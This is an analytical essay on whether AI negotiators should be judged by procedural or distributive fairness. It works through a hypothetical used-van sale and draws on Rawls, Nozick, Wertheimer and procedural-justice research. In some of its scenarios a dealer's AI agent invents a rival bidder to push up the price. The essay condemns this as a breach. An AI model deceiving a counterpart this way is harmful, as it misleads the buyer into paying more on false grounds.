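# Procedural and distributive fairness as standards for AI negotiators

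## Two ways to judge a negotiated deal

An AI negotiator is a software system, today usually running on a large language model, that makes, answers and accepts offers on someone's behalf. There are two broad standards for judging whether it treats the other party fairly. A procedural standard judges the negotiator by how it reached the deal, such as whether it told the truth or gave the other party enough time to decide. A distributive standard judges it by how the deal divides the value between the parties.

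In *Perceptions of Fairness in Negotiation*, a survey of research on human bargaining, Welsh (2004) ties distributive fairness to people's sense that they got their fair share of the benefits, and procedural fairness to how they perceive the process that produced the outcome. Both definitions concern perception, but a buyer can feel well treated and be mistaken, so someone writing a standard for an AI negotiator also needs to know what actually happened.

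AI agents already negotiate over real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its AI model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, then gave each of them an agent in an office marketplace. The agents posted listings, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals without going back to their humans for approval. In the run that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent asked $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65.

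Other AI systems negotiate with a person. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay 5000 Extra for Used X3* describes a Toronto dealership whose AI, "Quinn", questioned the owner of a 2021 BMW by text message and offered him C$27,162.79 for the car. According to Carscoops, the owner did not know that he was dealing with an AI. Zee News' *I sold my dad's car to an AI bot* relays a LinkedIn post by a man in India who sold his father's car to a voice bot. He wrote that the bot argued from market value and depreciation, asked for his final price, said it would consult a senior, and then agreed. Buyers can also hire AI agents. The service in KGTV's *AI car-buying service CarEdge helps shoppers save money, skip dealership pressure* haggles with dealers for $50 a month, but the customer can read the conversations and makes the final choice. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) uses experiments to study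 what could go wrong when language models negotiate for both sides of a consumer sale.

### The van and its $4,000

Suppose a dealer's AI agent sells a used van to a private buyer. The dealer is the agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for. The buyer is the counterpart, the person it negotiates with but does not represent. The dealer would accept $6,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $10,000. All figures about the van are invented.

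Each of the two numbers is a party's reservation value, or limit, which is the worst price at which that party still prefers the deal to no deal. Unlike an asking price or a hope, a limit depends on what the party could do instead. The textbook chapter *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting*, by Folberg, Golann and colleagues (2010), reprints an explanation by the law professor Russell Korobkin. A man who wants to buy a catering business, and who could have an identical one elsewhere for $190,000, should pay no more than that. If he thinks the first business is worth $10,000 more to him than the alternative, his limit rises to $200,000. If he then finds a third, similar to the first, at $175,000, his limit falls to $175,000. The limits for the van arise the same way. Perhaps a wholesaler would buy it from the dealer for $6,000, while the buyer has seen a comparable van across town at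 $9,500 and would pay $500 extra for this one's lower mileage.

The gap between the limits is the surplus, here $4,000. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a glossary for MIT students, calls it the bargaining range and points out that it can be negative, in which case there is no deal unless one side changes its limit. When it is positive, any price between the limits leaves both sides better off than walking away, and the price determines how much each side gains. At a price *p*, the dealer gains *p* − $6,000 and the buyer gains $10,000 − *p*. These gains always add up to $4,000, so the buyer's share of the surplus is ($10,000 − *p*) / $4,000.

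At $8,000 each side gains $2,000, an equal split. At $9,700 the dealer gains $3,700 and the buyer $300, which is 7.5% of the surplus. People often don't behave as though simply gaining something is enough, though some would say the second deal is acceptable because the buyer is still better off than without the van. Welsh cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. About a fifth of the responders turned down offers that would have made them money. Unlike those responders, the van buyer sees only a price and not the whole sum being divided.

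This is also why the surplus is easy to confuse with figures that are much easier to get. The $65 for the folding bike was the midpoint between two offers, and each side expects to move from its offer. It would be the midpoint of the surplus only if both agents had started equally far from their limits. CarEdge's founder told KGTV that customers save a little over $1,500 per transaction. Even if that is right, one would still need to know how low the dealer would have gone to tell how a sale divided its surplus.

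### Honest and dishonest, even and lopsided

We can see where the two standards differ by changing only the process and the price, while keeping the van and the limits the same. For now, we assume that the procedural standard forbids deception and the distributive standard requires a roughly equal split.

| What the agent did | Price | Buyer's share of surplus | Procedural standard | Distributive standard |
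|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargained honestly | $8,000 | 50% | Met | Met |
| Bargained honestly | $9,700 | 7.5% | Met | Breached |
| Lied about a rival bidder | $9,700 | 7.5% | Breached | Breached |
| Lied about a rival bidder | $8,000 | 50% | Breached | Met |

In the honest sale, the agent describes the van accurately, gives the buyer the weekend to think, and settles with the buyer on $8,000, midway between their offers.

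In the honest sale at $9,700, the agent behaves the same way, except that it opens at $9,900 and lowers its price slowly. It never states a falsehood, and when the buyer asks for its lowest price, it declines to say. The buyer knows little about van prices, asks for a discount, gets $200 off and signs. An auditor who applies only a procedural standard finds nothing to object to in the transcript. An auditor who applies a distributive standard finds a breach because the price is $1,700 above the midpoint, and hardly needs the transcript to do so.

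Suppose the agent falsely claims that another bidder has offered $9,600. The buyer's own limit is still $10,000, but she now believes the dealer has no reason to accept less than $9,600, so the surplus appears to be only $400. At a price of $9,700, she seems to get $300 of that, or three quarters. The false bid raises the price and also makes it look generous. The sale fails both standards, for separate reasons. It is procedurally unfair because the agent invented the bidder, and a later discount wouldn't change that. It is distributively unfair because of the price, and would be even if the agent had said nothing false.

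In the last case, the agent tells the same lie, but the buyer replies that the other bidder can have the van and starts to leave. The agent then comes down to $8,000. She has lost no money compared with an equal split, so a purely distributive standard gives no ground for complaint. Under a procedural standard, the agent has failed just as badly as it did at $9,700.

The two standards lead to the same judgment when the process is honest and the split even, and when the agent lies to get a lopsided price. They lead to different judgments of the honest sale at $9,700 and the dishonest one at $8,000, so choosing between the standards is in effect choosing how to treat those two sales. The Indian voice bot example shows how little the price reveals about the process. The seller received the same amount whether or not there was a senior to consult, but the bot told him the truth only if there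 was one.

The equal split stands in for any rule of fair division. Welsh lists four principles by which people judge a division: equality, need, generosity (nobody should come out ahead of the others) and equity (reward in proportion to contribution). A buyer who needs the van to earn a living might claim more than half the surplus on grounds of need, and a dealer who rebuilt the gearbox might claim more on grounds of equity. Bargaining theorists have added formal solutions. Another rule would move the fair price up or down from $8,000, but distributive fairness would still depend on the division, and procedural fairness on the parties' conduct.

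### Bargaining without a judge

Much of what researchers know about fair process comes from asking people whether a procedure was fair when someone else made the decision, such as a judge ruling on a claim or a manager deciding on a pay rise. Welsh reports that people across many settings and countries judge a procedure's fairness by the same qualities: a chance to tell their story, a decision maker who takes it into account, even-handed treatment, and dignity.

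A negotiation has no such decision maker. In the law review article *Just Negotiation*, Hollander-Blumoff asks whether procedural justice can exist where "no one can set rules and no one can impose a decision". Courts have due process, arbitrators answer to courts if they stray too far, and mediators promise to be unbiased, but negotiators have few rules. She argues that fair process still matters in negotiation, and Welsh points to studies of mediation in which the parties judged fairness largely by how they treated each other. But Hollander-Blumoff limits her argument to legal disputes, where a plaintiff can go to trial if settlement talks fail. She leaves out transactional bargaining, partly for lack of data and partly because no third party is ready to decide if talks fail. The van sale is transactional, so if talks fail, the dealer falls back on the wholesaler and the buyer on the van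 across town.

The other difference is loyalty. A dealer's AI can let the buyer speak, take account of what she says and stay polite, but it cannot be even-handed in the way a judge is, because it works for the dealer. Hollander-Blumoff raises the same difficulty for lawyers, whose duty to press the client's case is hard to reconcile with fairness to the opponent. Lowering the price of the van from $9,700 to $8,000 costs the dealer $1,700. An honesty rule also costs the dealer money whenever a lie would have worked. Albin (1992), in *Fairness Issues in Negotiation*, notes that talk of fairness always raises the question "Fair to whom?", and a loyal agent can readily answer that it means fair to its principal.

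Any duty toward the buyer therefore limits what the agent may do for the dealer, and someone has to impose it. That could be the dealer, a marketplace operator, a legislature, or the company that built the model. Some AI developers have imposed such duties in their written rules.

### Four tests for a usable standard

Whoever writes the standard, it has to pass four tests before anyone can hold an agent to it.

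It must be possible to state a fairness standard for an AI negotiator as a rule, such as "Never mention an offer that nobody has made" or "Settle within $200 of the midpoint between the two parties' limits." "Be fair" doesn't qualify, because the two sides may disagree about what is fair. Welsh describes an experiment in which people learned the facts of a collision between a car and a motorcycle and then bargained over a settlement. Nearly all of those who named a fair settlement before learning which side they would represent reached agreement. Among those who knew their side from the start, the motorcyclists tended to think a large award fair and the drivers a small one, and they had great trouble settling. An instruction to be fair, written by a dealer and read by a buyer, could lead to the same disagreement.

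An agent must be able to apply a fairness standard with the information it has. The dealer's AI knows about the $6,000, but the buyer keeps her $10,000 to herself, so the agent cannot calculate the midpoint even though the rule is clear. Honesty rules can have the same problem. If a salesman types an imaginary bid into the agent's instructions, the agent will pass it on with no way of knowing it is false. An agent can also get its own side's numbers wrong. Quinn's offer in Toronto matched, to the cent, what the owner still owed on his car. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the dealership withdrew the offer, saying the chatbot had confused the loan payout with the purchase price, and reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC got in touch.

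An auditor must be able to check afterwards whether the agent met the standard. With the transcript and the dealer's log of offers, an auditor can quickly establish whether the rival bidder existed. To check the division, the auditor needs both parties' limits, and the buyer's may not be written down. Asking her later is a weak substitute, since she has a reason to name a low figure. Asking whether the deal felt fair is even weaker. In Project Deal, some sellers got less for the same goods because a less capable model represented them, and the fairness ratings did not show it. A standard is specifiable if an author can write it as a rule, the agent has enough information to follow it, and an auditor can check it.

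Finally, the appearance of fairness must not be enough to meet a standard. Suppose a rule says that the agent must give the buyer a say. The agent asks whether she has any concerns, thanks her for the answer and changes nothing. She may well be pleased. Welsh cites research in which people judged a procedure fairer when they had the chance to speak, even if that chance came only after the decision. She also reports that people react very badly to fairness they recognize as a sham, but that reaction protects only people who notice the sham. Rules about the division can also be met in appearance only. Suppose that the midpoint rule applies and the buyer has told the agent her true limit, $10,000. The dealer would still take $6,000 but enters $9,400 as his lowest price. The agent sets the price halfway between $9,400 and $10,000, at $9,700, and in the log it appears to have divided the surplus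 equally.

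## Deciding whether a fair process is enough

A rule about dividing the surplus is hard to apply because parties can hide their limits or misstate them. It would be much easier to judge the agent only by its conduct and not by the price, but that works only if a fair process is enough to make the price fair. The honest sale at $9,700 is the hard case because it left the buyer with 7.5% of the surplus.

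Two political philosophers gave the best-known arguments that a fair process can make its outcome just, though they disagreed about whether a just state may redistribute wealth. Both were writing about whole societies, so it takes some work to apply their arguments to the sale of a used van.

### A cake, a trial and a bet

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. Suppose several people want to share a cake equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece. Since the others will leave him the smallest slice, he does best by cutting equal ones. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because we know the right result in advance and the procedure is sure to produce it. He thinks such cases are rare, if not impossible, when the practical stakes are high.

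A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. We know the right result, which is that the court convicts the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but no rules of evidence can guarantee it. A court may convict an innocent person even though everyone involved followed the rules.

Gambling illustrates pure procedural justice, in which there is no standard for the right result apart from the procedure. If people make a series of fair bets, any resulting distribution of money is fair, or at least not unfair. Rawls requires that the gamblers bet voluntarily and under fair conditions, that nobody cheats, and that each bet has an expected gain of zero. The gamblers must also actually make the bets. Almost any distribution of money could have come from some series of fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't justify a distribution.

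Even someone who is certain that $8,000 is the fair price for the van has no procedure that is sure to reach it. The person cutting the cake can see all of it, but neither the dealer nor the buyer can see the whole $4,000. If there is a right price, honest bargaining is like a trial, which can reach the wrong result without anyone being at fault, and a sale at $9,700 is unfair. If there is no right price apart from the bargaining, honest bargaining is like a bet, and $9,700 is as fair as $8,000. Anyone who wants a process-only standard has to take the second view.

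The comparison with betting requires even odds as well as voluntary play without cheating. A casino with an honest roulette wheel doesn't cheat or force anyone to play, but its odds favor the house, so its bets are not fair as Rawls defines them. An agent that has negotiated thousands of sales may have a similar edge over someone who buys a van once in ten years. If even odds in bargaining mean that neither side can expect to gain more than the other, the equal split still applies as an average over many sales. A single sale at $9,700 would then be no cause for complaint, but a long run of them should make an auditor suspect that the odds are uneven.

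Rawls applies pure procedural justice to the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social institutions. He wants to design these so that whatever distribution results is just, at least within a certain range. He thinks it is a mistake to require each transaction to be just when viewed in isolation. So in a just society, nobody would need to check how the gains from a van sale were split.

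He contrasts this with allocative justice, which divides a given stock of goods among people with known needs who neither produced the goods nor have a prior claim to them. He finds it natural to divide such goods by need or equally. The $4,000 resembles such a stock in that neither party could have produced it alone. But the dealer already owns the van and the buyer her money, and there is nothing to share until they trade.

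Rawls protects individual deals only if the basic structure is just, because he thinks a fair procedure exists only against that background. Suppose banks have refused the buyer a loan because of her race, and this dealer is the only one who will sell to her on credit. The dealer's agent may be honest, but on Rawls's account its honesty does not make $9,700 a fair price. His account does not show that the price is unfair either, since he offers no separate test for single sales. Someone writing a standard for AI negotiators cannot reform the banks, and an auditor who reads only the transcript will not learn what the banks did.

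### Owning the van and owning the money

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) does not rely on the basic structure. In its seventh chapter, he argues that whether people's holdings are just depends on how they came to have them. His entitlement theory has three principles. The principle of justice in acquisition covers how someone may come to own something previously unowned; roughly, taking it must not leave others worse off. The principle of justice in transfer covers how ownership passes from one person to another. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, both parties must enter the transaction voluntarily, without fraud or theft. The principle of rectification covers how to address past breaches of the other two.

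In Nozick's theory, leaving rectification aside, people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly from nature or received by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. If everyone is entitled to their holdings, the distribution is just, however unequal. Nozick contrasts this with "patterned" principles, which require holdings to match some feature such as need or merit, and with principles based only on who ends up with what. A rule that the parties must split the surplus equally is of the last kind, because under it the fairness of the price doesn't depend on how they arrived at it.

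Nozick's best-known argument against such principles is about the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from any distribution we consider just, such as an equal one. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. Over the season a million people come to watch, and he collects $250,000. The first distribution was just by assumption, each fan chose to pay the 25 cents, and those who stayed at home still have their shares. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust. To preserve the old one, the state would have to either forbid people from paying Chamberlain or repeatedly take the money back.

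The argument still has defenders. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (2026), published by the libertarian Mises Institute, rejects the objections that Chamberlain owes society compensation and that the distribution of wealth is morally arbitrary. It concludes that there is no case for redistribution.

Under Nozick's theory, the dealer may keep the $9,700 because he bought the van from its previous owner, the buyer earned her money and paid voluntarily, and the agent told her nothing false. It makes no difference that he would have accepted $6,000. If the agent invented a rival bidder, the transfer involved fraud and was unjust, whether the price was $9,700 or $8,000. In all four sales, the theory leads to the same judgment as the simple procedural standard that forbids deception.

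It also requires two things that the transcript would not provide. The first is the van's ownership history. If a thief had stolen the van before the dealer bought it, the sale would be unjust however well the agent behaved. The second is an estimate of what would have happened without the injustice, which is needed for rectification. Suppose that an honest agent would have sold the van for $8,900. Then the lie that led to a price of $9,700 cost the buyer $800. So an auditor can find a breach without knowing what price is fair, but cannot work out the compensation without estimating the price that honest bargaining would have produced.

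In an earlier chapter, Nozick argues that we can't say where a price should fall between the most one person would pay and the least the other would accept, because we have no acceptable theory of a fair price. The best way to find out what two people would agree on is to let them negotiate.

But in the same passage Nozick criticizes a rule that would let anyone infringe another person's rights as long as they pay full compensation, meaning just enough to leave the victim no worse off. The infringer would then get the whole benefit of the exchange, and Nozick calls this way of distributing it "unfair and arbitrary". So even he thinks a division can be unfair, at least when one side takes the whole benefit without the other's consent. In the honest sale at $9,700, the dealer takes 92.5% of the surplus. On Nozick's theory, this is acceptable because the buyer agreed to it.

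### What the buyer agreed to

In *Wilt Chamberlain Revisited*, Barbara Fried (1995) questions whether a valid transfer settles who has a right to the surplus. She separates a right to a thing from a right to its "surplus value", which comes from scarcity and not from the owner's labor. People pay extra to see Chamberlain because hardly anyone else can play like him. The fans may be free to pay him, but Chamberlain's right to keep all the money needs a further argument.

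Scarcity also accounts for much of the surplus in the van sale. The buyer's limit depends on the price of the van across town. If there were 20 such vans at $7,000 each, her limit would be $7,500, including the extra $500 for lower mileage. The surplus would shrink from $4,000 to $1,500, even though the dealer's van would be the same. Fried's argument therefore casts doubt on the claim that the dealer is entitled to the $3,700 because he owns the van.

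It is harder to say who should get the money instead. The buyer did nothing to create the scarcity either, so weakening the dealer's claim does not strengthen hers. This is a serious gap in a standard that would move money from the dealer to the buyer, though it matters less if the question is what the state may tax. *"Wilt Chamberlain Revisited" Revisited* (2015) also disputes Fried's argument itself, replying that the Lockean and Nozickian principles she accepts do not support her conclusion. It is indeed hard to see what would remain of the dealer's right to sell the van if he had no right to what people will pay for it.

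In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, G. A. Cohen (2009) argues that fans who consent to pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play may not be willing to let him become much richer than everyone else. People who value living in an equal society might refuse to buy tickets if they considered what the sales would lead to. Cohen is partly concerned that large holdings can give a person unacceptable power over others, which is a reason to limit them however he came by them.

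The van buyer likewise agreed to pay $9,700, but not to a division of the surplus, since she never knew what the surplus was. This alone proves little, because buyers rarely know a seller's limit, and hardly any sales would be valid if consent required them to know it. Nor does an extra $1,700 give a dealer much power over anyone. Cohen's objection has more force when the same agent works for many dealers. If it sold 100,000 vans a year (an invented figure) at $1,700 above the midpoint, dealers would receive $170 million that an equal split would have left with buyers, and no buyer agreed to that total. This is more a reason for a regulator or marketplace operator to monitor overall prices than a reason to change the price of one van.

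Nozick and Cohen also disagree about what makes a choice voluntary. Nozick held that a person who has only bad options still chooses voluntarily if the people who limited those options acted within their rights. Cohen objected that, on this view, a justly imprisoned criminal is not forced to stay in prison.

Suppose the buyer's old van breaks down on Friday and she will lose a delivery contract unless she has another by Monday. Every other dealer has closed for the weekend. Nobody has wronged her, so by Nozick's definition she buys voluntarily. We could also say that she is forced to buy but her agreement is still valid, like that of a patient who agrees to an operation he needs to survive. Either way, a rule that the buyer must agree voluntarily is too vague to audit unless it names the kinds of pressure that make an agreement invalid.

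### A deal that benefits both sides and still exploits

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). Alan Wertheimer argued in his book *Exploitation* (1996) that the victim need not lose by it. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert meets someone who will sell her a bottle of water for $1,000. She values her life at more than that, so both of them are better off if she buys the water. The seller has told no lies, but he still seems to have taken unfair advantage of her.

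The hiker gained compared with no sale but lost compared with a sale at a fair price, so whether we say the seller harmed her depends on which comparison we use. Similarly, the van buyer is $300 better off than with no van but, if $8,000 is the fair price, $1,700 worse off than she should be. These comparisons explain how a deal can be unfair to someone who benefits from it, but they don't establish what the fair price is.

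An equal split is the wrong standard for the hiker's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that she values her life at $1 million and that the water is worth almost nothing to the seller. At a price of $1,000 she gets 99.9% of the surplus, so if taking most of the surplus were exploitation, she would be exploiting him. To split it equally, he would have to charge her about $500,000. An unequal division is therefore not a reliable sign of exploitation, and the buyer's 7.5% share does not by itself show that the dealer exploited her.

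Wertheimer proposes a different test. The fair price is what the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market in which neither side has an advantage in information or is under undue pressure. John Locke similarly thought that a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because that was the going rate there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sold for 100.

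Under Wertheimer's test, whether the van's price is fair depends on what well-informed buyers in a competitive market would pay for such a van. If they would pay about $9,700, the price is fair even though this buyer gets only $300 of the surplus. The $9,500 asking price for the van across town is some evidence for that figure, but it is only one asking price. If informed buyers would pay $7,500 and she simply hasn't looked around, the dealer has profited from her ignorance. Her $10,000 limit also reflects that ignorance, since it would drop to about $7,500 as soon as she found the other vans. Evenly splitting the surplus between $6,000 and $10,000 would give a price of $8,000, which is still $500 more than informed buyers would pay.

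Critics question both of Wertheimer's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that acquiring information takes time and money, and that people may fairly profit from having it. A person who has forgotten her lunch may pay more for a sandwich without being treated unfairly, although many would object to a rescuer who demanded $100,000 from someone drowning. The degree and source of the pressure seem to matter. The same seems true of information, since a dealer may fairly profit from years of learning what vans are worth, but not from deceiving the buyer about a van's value.

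The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation occurs only when an earlier injustice, by anyone, lets one side gain more from a deal and leaves the other with less. A dealer who gets a higher price because racist banks have turned the buyer away exploits her, even if he had nothing to do with the banks, but he doesn't exploit her if the price is higher just because she hasn't looked around. Steiner's view also implies that the man selling water in the desert doesn't exploit the hiker if she got lost without anyone wronging her, so anyone who is sure that he does will need a different account.

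The encyclopedia classes Wertheimer's and Steiner's accounts as procedural because both concern defects in how an exchange came about. A defender of a process-only standard could accept much of what Wertheimer says by adding information and freedom from undue pressure to the requirements of a fair process. But an auditor who applies Wertheimer's test has to compare the price with a benchmark. The test therefore assumes that there is a right price, which makes bargaining more like Rawls's example of a criminal trial than his example of a bet.

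### Better than no deal

Defenders of the honest sale at $9,700 can reply that the dealer could have sent the van to the wholesaler without wronging this buyer. Instead he made her an offer that left her $300 better off, and she accepted it. They can argue that if it was permissible not to sell to her, it was also permissible to sell to her on terms that benefited her.

This reply relies on the nonworseness claim, which *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* defines as the claim that a transaction cannot be morally worse than no transaction if both sides consent to it and benefit from it. Wertheimer rejects this claim.

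One answer to the nonworseness claim is that some duties apply only to those who choose to act. A shopkeeper may close on Sundays. If he opens and charges Black customers twice as much as white ones, he wrongs them, even though those who buy from him prefer the deal to finding the shop shut. His right to stay closed does not entitle him to open on any terms he likes. So the dealer may have no duty to sell the van but still have a duty to sell it fairly if he does. The example refutes the nonworseness claim as a general principle, but it does not establish a duty to charge less than $9,700, because racial discrimination is wrong for reasons that don't apply to an ordinary high price.

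Mutual benefit alone cannot justify the sale either. When the agent invents a rival bidder and sells the van for $9,700, the buyer also gains $300 compared with no deal. Anyone who thinks this sale is wrong but the honest one is acceptable must be relying on the difference in her consent.

One can also think that a deal is wrong but that outsiders should allow it. Wertheimer separates the moral weight of exploitation, which concerns whether it is permissible, from its moral force, which concerns whether third parties should intervene. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* defends such a view about low wages. The distinction matters because different people can write the standard. A dealer who believes that $9,700 is unfair has a reason to tell his own agent not to charge it. A marketplace operator or a legislature also has to consider how enforcing a limit would affect buyers.

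No deal is often the wrong comparison for that purpose. If a rule required a price of $8,000, the dealer would still have reason to sell, because he would make $2,000 more than by selling to the wholesaler. The buyer would gain $2,000 instead of $300. If the rule required $5,900, he would send the van to the wholesaler and she would get nothing. Even the $8,000 rule could reduce the number of vans for sale over time, if dealers need the profit from some sales to cover losses on others. Locke made this point about merchants who could not charge high prices in good markets. The nonworseness claim is therefore more useful as a warning against rules that prevent deals than as a defense of any particular price between the two limits.

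Another defense appeals to the parties' freedom to set their own price. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that there is good reason to think both sides gave valid consent in many standard examples of exploitation. Valid consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, as when an invitation turns a trespasser into a guest. If it does so here, many supposed cases of exploitation are not wrong. An adult who understands the contract, has a weekend to think and would rather have the van than $9,700 seems to have given valid consent, and forbidding the sale would overrule her decision.

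This is a good objection to a law that capped van prices. It has less force against a dealer's own standard, since telling his agent to charge less takes no freedom away from the buyer. Her consent may also give the dealer a right to the $9,700 without showing that the price was fair. Similarly, a man who agrees to pay his neighbor $300 for a lift to the hospital owes the money, but he can still think that his neighbor should have asked for less. People who think that consent answers every complaint about price will reject this distinction, and no fact about the van sale will settle the disagreement.

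### When a process-only standard holds

Anyone who writes a process-only standard must believe that no price is right independently of the bargaining. Someone who thinks the buyer deserves half the surplus cannot consistently adopt such a standard. To them, rules on honesty and time are at best a way of getting closer to an equal split at $8,000, and a sale at $9,700 means the rules have failed.

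The fair process must also have actually taken place. Rawls's point about bets rules out the defense that honest bargaining would have led to the same price, which would tempt an agent that can predict how people bargain. So the sale in which the agent invents a bidder and then comes down to $8,000 is still a breach, even if an honest agent would have agreed to exactly $8,000.

The dealer must own the van, and the buyer's consent must be valid. Valid consent requires at least that she has not been deceived, understands what she is signing and can refuse. If the defense relies on the comparison with fair bets, the agent also must not have too great an advantage in skill or information.

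The buyer's alternatives also matter. If several dealers within reach sell similar vans and post their prices, a buyer who can compare them is unlikely to pay far more than the going rate. Competition then limits the price, partly as a distributive rule would. If only one dealer will lend to her, an honest conversation does little to hold down the price. If the others refuse because of her race, neither Rawls nor Steiner would accept that honesty makes the deal fair.

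Rawls also accepts the outcome of a fair process only if it falls within a certain range. A process-only standard could likewise set an outer limit on outcomes, as contract law does with unconscionability, a doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair bargain. But the more often that limit applies, the less the standard relies on process alone.

If all these conditions hold, the dealer's agent can sell the van for $9,700 and meet the standard. But an auditor cannot confirm that they hold from the transcript alone, which may contain nothing about other dealers, the banks or who owned the van before. Rawls thought pure procedural justice had a practical advantage because nobody has to keep track of each person's changing circumstances. A marketplace operator could gain that advantage by checking ownership records, competition and access to credit before letting agents bargain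 there, and then leaving individual prices alone. If it finds that many buyers have only one dealer available, it would have to check the prices too.

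## Using the evidence on when people accept unfavorable outcomes

People accept an outcome more readily when they judge the process behind it fair, which researchers call the fair process effect. A dealer defending the honest sale at $9,700 could also cite this effect, arguing that if buyers who pay that price to an honest agent are satisfied, nobody needs a rule about the price.

The effect is well supported, but few studies have tested it in bargaining, and fewer still in bargaining where one side is a machine. Even where the effect occurs, an auditor has to work out what a buyer's satisfaction implies about the price.

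### A say and a veto

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker started this line of research with their book *Procedural Justice* (1975). According to Hollander-Blumoff, they found that people were more satisfied with a procedure for settling disputes when they thought it was fair, whether or not the result favored them. Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, the chance to present evidence before a decision, from decision control, a say in the decision itself. A litigant in court has process control but not decision control. The people they studied wanted to keep a large share of process control even when someone else made the decision.

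Robert Folger's *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (1977) examined how "voice", the chance to express one's views, combines with improvements in the outcome to affect people's sense of inequity. Voice has since become a standard element of a fair procedure.

The van buyer's position is almost the reverse of a litigant's. She can veto the sale, although she cannot make the dealer lower his price. Her process control depends on how the dealer has set up the agent. She has a good deal of control if the agent lets her describe the van across town and takes it into account, but almost none if it accepts only a number from her. Litigants may care so much about presenting their case because they cannot walk away from the ruling, so we should not assume that voice matters as much to someone who can walk away.

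### Process matters most when the price is bad

In *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed results from 45 independent samples and found that the effects of process and outcome depend on each other. People react much better to a bad outcome if they think the process was fair, but the process makes less difference to them when the outcome is good. The outcome also matters more to people who think the process was unfair.

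To illustrate the pattern with the van, suppose buyers rate their willingness to accept the deal from 0 to 10. The ratings are invented.

| What the buyer believes about the agent | Rating at $8,000 | Rating at $9,700 | Difference due to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was honest | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| It lied to her | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| **Difference due to process** | 1 | 4 | |

The buyer's rating is one point higher at $8,000 if she thinks the agent was honest, and four points higher at $9,700. The higher price lowers her rating by two points if she thinks the agent was honest and by five if she thinks it lied. She gives the lowest rating when the price is high and she thinks the agent lied. Brockner and Wiesenfeld likewise found that people reacted especially negatively when a bad outcome followed an unfair process.

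One experiment in their review, by Jerald Greenberg (1993), measured how much money people stole, not just their opinions. People did a clerical task for fair or unfair pay. Greenberg also varied how validly the experimenter measured their performance and how considerately he treated them. Those who received unfair pay through an unfair procedure stole the most.

The same pattern appeared in studies of layoffs, pay freezes, a smoking ban and arbitration hearings, and in samples from Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands as well as the United States. The rare exceptions mostly concerned how people evaluated themselves. But Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect size, because they thought the measures, which ranged from theft to loyalty toward an employer, were too varied to combine. They also described in detail only studies that found a significant interaction on at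 least one major measure. Their review is therefore better evidence that the pattern is widespread than that it is large or appears in every study that tests for it.

If the pattern holds for van sales, a dealer gains the most from appearing fair when his price is highest. Complaints would also be a poor way to find agents who break the honesty rule. A buyer who pays $8,000 after an agent invents another bidder would be nearly as willing to accept the deal as after an honest sale, even if she suspects the lie, so she may never complain.

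### Litigants who could reject the award

Litigants who can reject an arbitrator's award are more comparable to a buyer who can refuse a van than employees are, since employees usually cannot refuse a pay freeze. In *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (1993), Allan Lind, Carol Kulik and colleagues studied litigants who had gone through arbitration attached to US federal courts, where either side could reject the award and go on to trial. Those who judged the procedure fair were more likely to accept the award. Accepting it was a real decision with money at stake, so the study is better evidence about behavior than a satisfaction survey would be.

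Hollander-Blumoff cites similar evidence from research on mediation about whether people keep agreements. Perceived procedural justice was a better predictor than initial happiness with the outcome of whether people were still honoring the agreement six months later.

Arbitrators and mediators are supposed to be neutral. When a neutral person listens carefully and applies the same rules to both sides, that is some reason to expect a reasonable award, so a litigant who accepts it because the hearing was fair may be reasoning well. The dealer's agent can listen just as carefully and still hold out for $9,700, so its listening gives the buyer much less reason to trust the price. The finding that people accept awards after a fair hearing may well carry over to the van sale, but the buyer would have less justification for accepting the price.

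### Law students negotiating a building dispute

Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler (2008), in *Procedural justice in negotiation*, looked for the effect in bargaining without a judge or arbitrator. In two studies, law students played attorneys in a simulated contract dispute. The clients were homeowners and contractors, according to Druckman and Wagner.

The first study's task was largely zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain was the other's loss, as with the price of the van. The second task had more integrative potential, or room for trades that benefit both sides. In a building dispute, for instance, a contractor with an idle crew might offer to redo the work, which could be worth more to the homeowner than it costs the contractor.

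The students rated how fair the process was, how good the agreement was for them, and how fair its terms were. The researchers compared the process ratings with the other two ratings and with the actual sums of money. They measured acceptance by asking how strongly each student would recommend the agreement to the client and how likely it was to be the basis of a good long-term outcome. There was no real client, so they could not observe whether a client would accept the agreement or keep to it.

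Students who thought the process was fairer were more enthusiastic about recommending the settlement, enjoyed the negotiation more, and found it more collaborative. Students were also more willing to accept the agreement when they thought it was good for their side or that its terms were fair.

In the largely zero-sum task, how fair students thought the process was had no relationship to how much money they got. Hollander-Blumoff concludes that fair treatment does not systematically "bamboozle" people into accepting poor outcomes, and does not ensure good ones. In the task with room for trades, a fairer process was associated with more exchange of information, a larger total gain and a more even division of it.

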